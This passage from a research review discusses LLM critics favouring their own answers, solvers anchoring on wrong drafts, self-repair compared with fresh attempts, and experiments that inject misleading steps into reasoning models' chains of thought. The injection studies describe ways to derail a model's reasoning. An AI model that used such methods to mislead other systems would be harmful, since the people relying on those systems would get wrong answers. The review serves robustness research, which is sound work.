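### Do critics favour their own work?

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the models simply preferred their own answers. In a smaller set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the six critics on average accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the difference was 10.5 points. The researchers conclude that general self-preference cannot fully explain the result for errors, but this holds only on average. For three of the six models, the two differences were nearly equal or the pattern was reversed. These three included MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio.

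A critic that accepts its own correct answers more often than other models' is not necessarily showing favouritism. If it checks answers by re-solving the problem, it will usually reach its own correct answer again, but it may reject another model's correct answer to a problem it cannot solve.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a more direct control. They had a critic choose between its own wrong answer and another model's better one, then replaced the critic's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. If the critic still chose the wrong answer, authorship could not be the reason. Across 16 models and nine datasets, 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong solutions with an average probability of 33 percent and other models' wrong solutions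 with an average probability of 38 percent.

General leniency cannot explain these choices, because the critic had to choose between two answers. Most of the choices seem to reflect the critic's trouble judging questions it had itself answered wrong. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answers than those of other models.

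*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that long reasoning before the verdict reduces a model's preference for its own wrong answers. With their stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for reasoning weakened the preference in some models but strengthened it in others, including several from the Qwen family. Newer models still rate their own answers highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every critic ranked its own medical answers higher than the other critics did, by 1.22 places on average.

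### Harder problems and stronger solvers

If shared errors caused most false acceptances, critics should accept wrong solutions less often on easy problems, because they can solve more of those problems themselves. *Variation in Verification* tested this on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and logical reasoning. It had 15 models write 64 solutions each per problem, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Every model judged a sample of right and wrong solutions from all 15.

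False rejections fell steadily as problems became easier, but false acceptances showed no clear trend. The transcripts suggest that false rejections fell because critics sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and they make fewer mistakes on easy problems. On one hard probability problem, GPT-4o rejected the correct answer, 1/3, because it had calculated 1/5. Solving easy problems more accurately did not clearly help critics catch errors in them.

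Labelling errors may explain part of this. Models make few mistakes on the easiest problems, so correct solutions that the researchers mislabelled as wrong would make up a larger share of the solutions labelled wrong there. The researchers rechecked answers with several programs and two language models, which should have caught most such cases.

Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their long reasoning mode, did accept fewer errors on easier problems, as one would expect if they used their solving ability when judging.

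The strength of the solver mattered much more than the difficulty of the problem. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution per problem from each solver. The critic's leniency and its ability to solve the problems were therefore the same in both cases, so neither can explain the 51-percentage-point difference.

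Shared errors could explain part of it, because a strong solver's mistakes may match the critic's more often. But Kim and colleagues found an average match rate of 60 percent on four-option questions, and at that rate the false acceptance rate would be only 60 percent even if Qwen2.5-72B failed every one of these problems. The match rate for this pair could be higher, since both models come from the same company. The other likely cause is that strong solvers write more coherent solutions. A weak solver often contradicts itself, and the critic can notice that without solving the problem.

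On problems of medium difficulty, models' ability to solve problems and their ability to judge solutions had a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, models that were better at solving were hardly better at judging. On easy problems, models that could solve about 90 percent or more differed widely in how well they judged.

### Errors on problems the critic can solve

*Variation in Verification* includes a pair of transcripts on a problem that seems well within the critic's ability. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, which happens in 1 + 25 = 26 of the 36 combinations, so the probability is 13/18.

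Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then also added the odd sums and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o's solution to the same problem left out the case in which both people pick 2. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, including its claim that both numbers had to be odd and the resulting answer of 25/36.

The researchers take the first verdict as proof that the critic could solve the problem. However, Llama's solution had listed the case that GPT-4o missed, so the critic may have needed that help. In both verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B used the list of cases it had been given. This is consistent with anchoring, but confirming it would require having Qwen2.5-72B answer the problem without seeing a solution.

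Shared errors can explain more false acceptance when the critic fails more of the problems. They can explain all of it for the medical models judging their own errors. If a critic reliably solves 95 percent of the problems, shared errors explain a false acceptance rate of at most 5 percent, or about 3 percent if the critic's wrong answers match the solver's 60 percent of the time. The critics that Lin and colleagues tested accepted wrong solutions far more often than that on questions they had answered correctly, though some of those correct answers may have been lucky.

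Leniency could explain the gap only if the critic either never worked out the right answer or worked it out and ignored it. A reliable solver that recalculated the answer independently would have strong evidence that the candidate was wrong, and even a lenient critic should then reject it. So something must keep the critic from using its own ability to solve the problem. It may read the solution without recalculating anything, or the solution may distort the recalculation.

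*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) offers some evidence that the text of a solution affects a critic's judgment regardless of which model wrote it. Critics judged answers with and without the chain of thought that had produced them, and seeing the chain misled them. The effect was similar whether the critic was judging its own answer or another model's.

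## Experiments that show a solver a wrong draft

Researchers can keep the task constant by having a model solve the same problem with and without a wrong draft in its prompt. Any difference in its scores then comes from the draft or the instructions that accompany it.

### Early experiments with Codex

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, applied Tversky and Kahneman's idea to Codex, an OpenAI model that completed programs, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Before each problem they placed a similar function. Its opening lines came from a known correct solution, but its last two lines only printed the function's inputs, which made it wrong. The real problem followed, with the same correct opening lines for Codex to continue.

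With one correct line to start from, Codex solved 47 percent of the problems without the misleading function and 30 percent with it. With seven correct lines, it solved 71 percent without the function and 40 percent with it. With no correct lines, the function did no harm (33 percent without it and 34 percent with it).

Codex often copied only part of the misleading function. When the prompt included at least one correct line, the function's loop appeared in 32 to 61 percent of the programs, but only 14 to 39 percent reproduced the whole function. When asked to find the elements that two lists share, for example, Codex combined the misleading function's loop with a correct step that adds an element to the result.

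The prompt did not label the first function as a failed attempt or include an instruction to check it. Codex was built to continue text, so it may have used the function as a pattern to follow.

### Contextual Drag

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported tests in which they asked 11 reasoning models to check draft solutions. The tests covered eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), reasoning about programs (CRUXEval) and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. For each task, the drafts came from the three open models that scored highest on it when working alone. The researchers removed these models' long chains of thought and kept only the finished solutions.

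The prompt instructed the model to check the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error and write a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". The model then had to solve the problem. It could adopt a draft it had marked correct and reuse sound ideas from one it had marked incorrect.

The researchers kept only problems on which the draft writers had both succeeded and failed, so some test sets were small. AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, contributed 10 of its 30 problems. Some of the results are below, as percentages of correct answers. HMMT is another mathematics contest.

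| Model | Test | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | MMLU-Redux | 67.3 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2024 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2024 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

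When shown wrong drafts, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 83 right answers out of 160 (16 answers to each of 10 problems) to 28, a drop that chance cannot explain. GPT-5's drop on AIME 2025 is less certain because it was only 12 answers out of 208. GPT-5 fell by a similar amount on HMMT 2025, from 91.1 to 84.8 percent, but lost almost nothing on the other two contests, so wrong drafts probably did hurt it a little on some problems. The published AIME 2025 scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are identical in all three conditions, which looks like a copying error, so the Gemini results need some caution.

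To save money, the researchers tested GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on mathematics. Wrong drafts lowered the scores of most of the open models more on general knowledge and the Game of 24 than on the math contests, so the stronger models' resistance may not extend to those tasks.

A wrong draft can also help. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on HMMT 2024 with wrong drafts than without them, perhaps because stronger models had written the drafts and some of the steps in them were correct.

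A right draft helps much more, raising GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9 to 73.1 percent on AIME 2024. If p is the share of drafts that are right, the model's expected score is 73.1p + 17.5(1 − p), which exceeds the 51.9 it scores without a draft when p is above about 0.62. The three models that wrote the drafts were right on about 72 percent of their attempts at these problems, so a draft picked at random from their work would have helped GPT-OSS-20B on average. Part of its loss on wrong drafts therefore came from trusting sources that deserved some trust. A better checker would still have gained from right drafts while losing less on wrong ones.

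The instruction to check the draft also caused part of the drop in accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3 percent on AIME 2024 with a wrong draft, compared with 17.5 percent when it had to check first. On AIME 2025 the two scores were 46.6 and 18.8 percent. On both contests, most of the model's drop appeared only when the prompt required a verdict before the solution. The model may have treated the check as its main task and put less effort into solving. On the Game of 24 the instruction made almost no difference, and on GPQA the Nemotron models did worse without it. A wrong draft therefore lowers accuracy by itself, but by less than the GPT-OSS-20B row in the table suggests.

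The researchers also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own latest solution, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead wrote independent solutions and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose.

### Measuring what the new solution keeps from the draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether the model copied anything from the draft, which a falling score alone can't show. In this game, a player must combine four whole numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of nodes that must be added, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into the other.

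A wrong draft for the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 might be (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which is 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives a solution, (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) = 24, that is one edit from the draft. Another solution, ((3 × 6) + 4) + 2 = 24, is five edits away because it groups the numbers differently.

When the prompt included a wrong draft, the models wrote expressions that were closer to it, on average, than those they wrote without it. This held when the researchers used two drafts, and when they removed the sentence that allowed the models to reuse sound ideas.

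A short distance is evidence that the draft influenced the new solution, but that solution can still be correct, as the first one in the example shows. The influence often lowered scores, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 78 to 42 percent on this puzzle. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models followed the draft's reasoning pattern. However, the distance compares only final expressions, and an average cannot distinguish many solutions that each borrow a little from a few that copy the whole draft.

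### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

Telling the models about the error should solve the problem if they had failed to notice it. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to say repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was wrong and that the model must not copy it.

The label helped some models a lot. On the four mathematics contests, an unlabelled wrong draft lowered Nemotron-32B's score by an average of 14 percentage points, and a labelled one lowered it by 5. On GPQA the model scored 64.9 percent with the labelled draft, close to its 66.8 percent without any draft. But for GPT-OSS-120B, the label increased the average loss on the contests from 14 points to 29. A true warning seems unlikely to make the draft's content more influential, and this model also did better on the contests when it did not have to check the draft, so the format of checking and then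 solving may be part of its trouble.

On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models given the labelled draft did better than they had with no draft. The questions are multiple-choice, so labelling the draft as wrong rules out one option.

The researchers then looked at cases in which the model had called the draft incorrect. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5 percent of problems after rejecting the draft, compared with 51.9 percent without one. On AIME 2025, Nemotron-7B solved 83.1 percent after rejecting the draft, compared with 67.8 percent without one. Nemotron-7B's gain is partly a selection effect, because a model is more likely to spot an error on a problem it can solve. The same effect should have raised GPT-OSS-20B's score, which makes its low score more striking. A control in which the model checked unrelated text before solving would show whether the draft or the checking caused the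 low score.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) retested five models on questions they had answered incorrectly, after telling them that their answer was wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 16.8 percent for a Llama model to 41.3 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Choosing another option at random would have succeeded 33.3 percent of the time. Two of the five models did much worse than that, so they must have repeated the rejected answer or preferred another wrong one. Ignorance explains why the models did not do well, but it does not by itself explain why two of them did worse than chance.

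### Cleaning up the draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of improving the draft before the model used it. In the first, the model rewrote the draft to correct its mistakes and then solved the problem with the new version in view. In the second, the model first wrote a general strategy from the problem alone. It then kept only the draft steps that it judged correct and that fitted the strategy, and used those steps to solve the problem.

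Filtering usually worked better than rewriting the draft. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6 percent alone and 22.7 percent with a wrong draft that it did not have to check. Rewriting the draft raised the score to only 27.0 percent, while filtering raised it to 58.4 percent. This is probably because rewriting starts from the flawed solution, so the draft can influence its own correction, whereas filtering uses a strategy that comes from a fresh look at the problem. On HMMT 2025, however, GPT-OSS-20B did better with rewritten drafts (62.2 percent) than with filtered ones (45.8 percent).

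Both methods at least double the computation. Some scores above the no-draft level, such as Nemotron-32B's 92.0 percent on HMMT 2025 after filtering (80.4 without a draft), may therefore reflect the extra computation. If a draft is known to be wrong, discarding it takes less computation than cleaning it, so the methods are useful only when the draft might be right.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 wrong drafts and 40,000 right ones, aiming to make it discard wrong drafts and start again but keep right ones. For each wrong draft, the training text was a correct rejection followed by a solution that the model had written without seeing any draft. For each right draft, it was a correct acceptance followed by the draft's answer.

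| Test | Wrong draft, before and after training | Right draft, before and after | Average of the two, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 → 40.6 | 73.1 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 45.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 → 20.7 | 73.6 → 49.0 | 46.2 → 34.9 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 → 19.2 | 70.3 → 44.9 | 41.8 → 32.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 → 27.8 | 76.8 → 49.1 | 49.0 → 38.5 |

The trained model scored higher with wrong drafts but 22 to 28 points lower with right ones. The last column gives its expected score if half the drafts are right. That score was unchanged by training on AIME 2024 and clearly lower on the other three contests. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right final answers raised the scores with wrong drafts by 2 to 5 points.

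### Fresh attempts compared with repairs

Programming tools often show a model its own failed program and ask it to fix the fault. Studies of this method, called self-repair, have usually compared it with a single attempt. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, argues that any improvement found this way may come just from having another try, rather than from seeing the failed program. The proper baseline is blind resampling, in which the model gets the original problem again with no reference to its failure.

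In July 2026, Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model for programming, on 378 short Python tasks. A model that failed a task could retry up to eight times. In one condition, it started from scratch each time. In the other three, it saw its failed program with only a notice that it had failed, with the test results, or with the test results and an instruction to first diagnose the fault in words. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

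| Model size | First attempt only | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | With test results | With results and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, repair with test results seems to gain 12 points over a single attempt, while fresh attempts gain 18. The differences at 7 billion parameters are small enough to be due to chance, and the diagnosis used two and a half times as much text as fresh attempts did.

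Repair fell behind because the models often returned almost the same program, even though they had been told in the prompt that it was wrong. When they saw their failed program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to it. Among fresh attempts, only 2 to 14 percent were nearly identical to the previous attempt.

To test whether a long prompt simply confuses a small model, Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt and found no measurable effect. This makes confusion a less likely explanation, although the added programs were correct, and an unrelated failed program would have been a closer comparison. Including the failed program also worsened results for two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, a model from a different company.

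Verma reports that the penalty for seeing the failed program shrinks as a model's first attempts improve, with a correlation of 0.96 across six configurations. The penalty shrinks partly because a better model has fewer tasks to retry. As a share of the tasks that failed the first time, the penalty was between 11 and 18 percent in five configurations and about 7 percent in the sixth, the largest Qwen model. So the evidence that better models are less affected by seeing the failed program comes mainly from that one model.

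İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested even smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks that eight earlier attempts had failed to solve, giving 290 combinations of task and model. The models solved 25 of these only when starting afresh and 7 only when shown their failed code. When the models repairing code also saw facts from the tests, repair and fresh attempts solved 26 each. These facts also did better than generic bullet points in the same layout, whereas Verma found no benefit from test results. The disagreement is unresolved, and İşcan's result for the facts reversed in a small separate sample. Neither study found that showing the failed program reliably beat starting afresh.

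Results for larger models are mixed. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, repair their own programs using error messages. All seven did better after repair than on their first attempts, and Arimbur found that repair compared better with resampling in the more capable models. But on *InteractBench* (2026), a set of competition problems in which a program must send queries to discover hidden information, models solved fewer problems with five rounds of revision than with five independent attempts.

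One explanation is that a failed attempt contains little useful information unless the model can find the error. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. A hard problem has an enormous number of possible reasoning chains, and ruling out one leaves the search almost as large as before. If the model can identify the first wrong step, it can rule out every chain that shares the steps up to and including that one, but otherwise it may keep restarting from a point after the error.

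A model may be able to use information about a failed attempt without seeing the attempt itself. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested models that write programs to control robots. When small Qwen models received written guidance about a failure, the share of failures they recovered from within five tries was 18 percentage points higher than with resampling. Guidance based on other runs of the same task worked about as well. Asking the models to edit the failed program worked much worse, but the instructions were also different, so the cause is uncertain.

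### Checking an arbitrary answer first

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, recommend putting a wrong answer in the prompt, although the findings above suggest leaving wrong answers out. They give the model a guess, tell it that the guess may be wrong, and ask it to check the guess before solving the problem. A solve-first critic does these steps in the opposite order. The guess is always "1" for mathematics and a random option for multiple-choice questions.

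They argue that models often go wrong by overlooking one of a problem's conditions, and that checking a guess forces the model to write the conditions out. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 cents is the tempting answer. To check a guess that the ball costs $1, a model must work out that the bat would then cost $2 and the pair $3. It has then used both conditions, and is more likely to reach the right answer.

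Wu and Yao turn this into a theorem. They argue that a check removes some wrong answers from those the model might give and keeps every right one, so it cannot lower the chance of a right answer. The theorem assumes that the model will follow any condition it has written down, and that the check will not make any remaining wrong answer more attractive. Anchoring would violate the second assumption, so the theorem cannot show that anchoring is absent, and the case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

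The method raised the score of every model tested, with the largest gains in mathematics. On GSM8K word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 61.6 to 74.5 percent and Qwen2.5-14B from 90.9 to 95.8. On the harder MATH-500 problems, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.6 to 52.6. GPQA scores rose by 1 to 5 points. The models wrote 22 to 46 percent more text, so part of the benefit may come from longer reasoning of any kind.

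Reasoning models also improved. Gemini 3 Pro reached 94.9 percent on GPQA, with about 30 percent fewer errors than before. The test has 198 questions, so the model made about 10 errors instead of 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But Wu and Yao also found cases, especially among the smaller models, in which a model solved a problem normally but failed after checking the guess. In one problem about eggs for omelettes, a model correctly rejected the guess, then counted a factor of three twice and answered 21 dozen eggs instead of 7. It did not copy the guess, so the extra step had interfered in some other way.

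### Why one wrong answer helps and another hurts

The most obvious difference is that "1" comes without any working, so a model can't borrow a wrong step from it or return a lightly edited version of it. Wu and Yao have some evidence for this explanation. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose when they repeated their method and passed only the latest answer to the next round, but it collapsed when they passed on the full reasoning and asked the model to refine it. The instructions also differed, and the reasoning accumulated from round to round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the working. The earlier finding that critics judged answers less well when they saw the chain of thought behind them is also consistent with this explanation.

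But in one experiment on programs, a full wrong draft helped the model much more than a fresh start, even without test results. Programming tasks have no trivial guess, so Wu and Yao had the model check its own complete program. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B failed about 31 of the 164 problems at first. It solved about 20 of those 31 after checking its program, compared with about 6 in a second independent attempt.

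Arimbur used the same model and problems as Wu and Yao but got a much smaller benefit. The model failed about 54 problems at first, and one round of repair with error messages fixed about 10 of them. Arimbur's prompts asked for code without explanation, whereas Wu and Yao's asked for step-by-step thinking. Perhaps a draft does less harm when the model reasons at length before rewriting it. Verma's models also gained from a written diagnosis, though much less. However, Cheng and colleagues' models reasoned at length and still lost accuracy.

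The plausibility of the wrong answer probably matters too. A ball obviously does not cost $1 when the ball and a bat cost $1.10 together, while Cheng and colleagues' drafts came from strong models and contained believable mistakes. Wu and Yao varied the guess and found that "2025" worked about as well as "1", but both are implausible for most problems. Wrong multiple-choice options are a better test because someone wrote them to be tempting. On GPQA, showing a wrong option did not give noticeably worse results than showing a random one, which is right a quarter of the time. Full wrong drafts on GPQA lowered the scores of most models in Cheng and colleagues' study by 16 to 30 points. This favours the explanation that the working does the harm, though the two studies used different models, and Cheng and colleagues left out the easiest and hardest questions.

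Some of the difference could also come from how the models usually approach a problem. Most of the models that gained from checking a guess were not reasoning models, and they might not otherwise have examined the problem's conditions. A reasoning model already does much of that, so it has less to gain. The missing experiment would give the same models the same plausible wrong answers, with and without the reasoning that led to them.

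### From the next solution to the verdict

These studies mostly measure the solution a model writes after seeing a wrong draft, whereas a critic's job is to judge the draft itself. A model may correctly reject a draft and then repeat its mistake, so it can succeed as a critic but fail as a solver. These studies also put the wrong steps in the prompt for the model to examine, rather than inserting them into the model's own chain of thought.

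Cheng and colleagues asked the models for a verdict on every draft but published only the accuracy of the final answers. Their figures for the Game of 24 still put an upper limit on how often each model rejected a wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 41.6 percent of the puzzles when shown a wrong draft, and 79.0 percent of those where it had called the draft incorrect. Even if all its right answers came from the puzzles where it rejected the draft, it can have rejected at most about 53 percent of the drafts (41.6 / 79.0). The same calculation gives at most 44 percent for Qwen3-8B and 75 percent for Nemotron-32B.

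The remaining 47, 56 and 25 percent include outputs with no readable verdict, so they overstate false acceptance to an unknown degree. The first two models failed 22 and 24 percent of the puzzles when solving them alone. If most of the remaining outputs were acceptances, these models accepted wrong drafts about twice as often as they failed alone. Nemotron-32B failed 20 percent alone, so its increase is small. Inability to check is very unlikely to explain the acceptances, because checking an answer to this puzzle takes three sums.

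GPT-OSS-20B is estimated to have rejected at most 61 percent of the wrong drafts on AIME 2024. After correctly rejecting a draft, it solved the problem only 28.5 percent of the time.

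## Experiments that insert misleading steps into a model's own reasoning

A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The model replies by continuing this text, so researchers can write the first part of the reply themselves and let the model continue it. With a reasoning model, they place their words inside the chain of thought and leave it unfinished, so the model can still revise its reasoning before it answers.

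Unlike the drafts in the previous section, the inserted text replaces work the model has already done. Researchers then measure recovery, meaning whether the model reaches the right answer despite the insertion. Nearly all of these experiments used open models because most companies that sell access to their models do not let users write the start of a reply.

### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

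In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (June 2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues tested five reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of unhelpful "thought". For example, one question asks for the value of a polynomial at 8, which is 3/56. An incorrect thought is an attempt at that question that reaches the wrong answer, 1/9. A misdirecting thought is a solution to a similar question, about the value at 6.

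The researchers first asked the models to classify each thought. They then inserted the same thoughts into the models' reasoning.

| Thought | Content | Recognition when asked | Recovery after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler such as "Let me check that" | Best of the four | Some loss of accuracy |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about an unrelated question | Nearly perfect in the large models | Severe loss |
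| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly altered question | Lower, but good in most models | Severe loss if the thought is complete |
| Incorrect | A faulty attempt at the right question | Poor in every model | Severe loss |

Without an insertion, every model answered more than 70 percent of the questions correctly. In the worst case, an insertion cut a model's accuracy by 92 percent, which would lower a score of 75 percent to 6 percent.

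Larger models were better at recognising bad thoughts but not always at recovering from them. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other model families, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, or did worse.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failed and 30 successful responses from the 70-billion-parameter model after these short irrelevant thoughts were inserted. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the other topic. It stopped to check itself at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked its steps for the wrong question. In 16 of the successes, it noticed the mix-up while reasoning. In another nine, it returned to the right question only when writing its final reply, and in the remaining five it got the right answer by luck.

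These failures are a kind of distraction. To show anchoring, a model would have to accept a mistake in a solution to the problem it was trying to solve. The incorrect thoughts come closer to testing that, but each was a complete attempt by a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters, including a final answer. A chain of thought normally stops after the final answer, so the tested models may have stopped there without checking anything.

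Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the thought tests whether the models lose accuracy because they stop too soon. It raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. But the models still reached no more than about half their normal accuracy on the first two kinds, so stopping too soon explains only part of the loss. A general instruction to watch for mistakes made almost no difference.

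### Distracting a model from a question it can solve

Some of those failures could have been on questions the models would have got wrong anyway. To rule this out, Li and Goyal (*Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, October 2025) based their main comparison of 15 open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on questions that every model had solved in all eight of its attempts. Inability or luck can explain little of any failure on these questions.

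For each question, the researchers took the model's own successful reasoning and cut it off at the start or after 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent. They then added the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question. If the model continued with that other question, its answer would be wrong.

On average, the models recovered 74.9 percent of the time in mathematics and 59.1 percent in programming. Their ordinary test scores poorly predicted how well they recovered, as this selection shows. All figures are percentages.

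| Model | Mathematics score without insertion | Recovery in mathematics | Recovery in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | not reported |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |

The distraction did the most harm at the start, before the model had written anything. Models usually begin by restating the question. When Li and Goyal kept that first paragraph before the distraction, average recovery in mathematics rose above 83.5 percent for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60 percent. Most of the models therefore seem to have lost track of the question, and having it restated in their own reasoning was usually enough for them to recover.

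Training affects this weakness. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from three teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although their ordinary scores were similar. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest that it did so because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering, whereas the students had been trained only on correct solutions.

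### One wrong step in otherwise sound reasoning

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata report much more favourable results in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026). They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They interrupted each model's correct reasoning at one of five points and made one of seven changes. Three were meant to mislead the model: a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated train of thought. Two added noise: random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The last two were meant to be harmless: a correct step written by another model or a paraphrase of the reasoning so far.

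The models continued each altered chain eight times, and most nearly always reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. The researchers also inserted several wrong steps into the reasoning on the logic problems, letting the model write a paragraph after each one. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8 percent after one wrong step and 99.1 percent after five. With the same increase in wrong steps, accuracy fell from 94.2 to 84.9 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 63.4 to 45.6 percent for one with 1.5 billion.

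Both studies included the 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the choice of models does not explain why the results differ from Yang and colleagues'. In the later study, the model could return to a stretch of its own sound reasoning, and the insertion was usually a single step with no final answer. The problems were also easier. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved, while Yang and colleagues had incorrect thoughts to insert only for questions that the same model had got wrong at least once in five attempts.

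Some of the inserted "wrong" steps may also have been right. In one published example, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the original number equal to nine times the original minus 12, which is correct and leads to the answer, 64. A language model wrote these steps, and if it often failed to make them wrong, the recovery rates are too high.

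Paraphrasing, which was meant to be harmless, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues explain this by how often the models expressed doubt, with phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" In undisturbed reasoning, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt. Most insertions raised that share for the next few sentences, and it was slightly higher in attempts that ended in a right answer. Paraphrasing removed many of the doubts from the earlier text, and the models then continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in only about 8 percent of sentences.

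The paraphrases may also have lost some content, since another language model judged 92 to 98 percent of a sample, but not all of it, to be equivalent to the originals. Still, it appears that a confident style can make a model less likely to check reasoning, even when the content is the same.

### Different errors and larger models

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked 13 models, including several commercial ones, to finish partial solutions corrupted in one of five ways. They used 100 school-level word problems for each kind of corruption. The table gives the average percentage of right answers and the largest loss for any model, in percentage points.

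| Corruption | Clean partial solution | Corrupted | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong arithmetic result | 96.4 | 78.4 | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
| A change of units | 94.8 | 86.2 | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 96.4 | 93.5 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 95.2 | 93.0 | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8 | 97.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

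In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The corrupted partial solution gave the sum as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved it and answered 27. The model got the right answer, 28, when the partial solution gave the correct sum.

When Gemini 3 Flash was given a solution containing 40 − 7 = 89, it called 89 a typo and corrected it. A simple program generated the arithmetic errors, so many were this implausible. More believable errors might have misled the stronger models more often.

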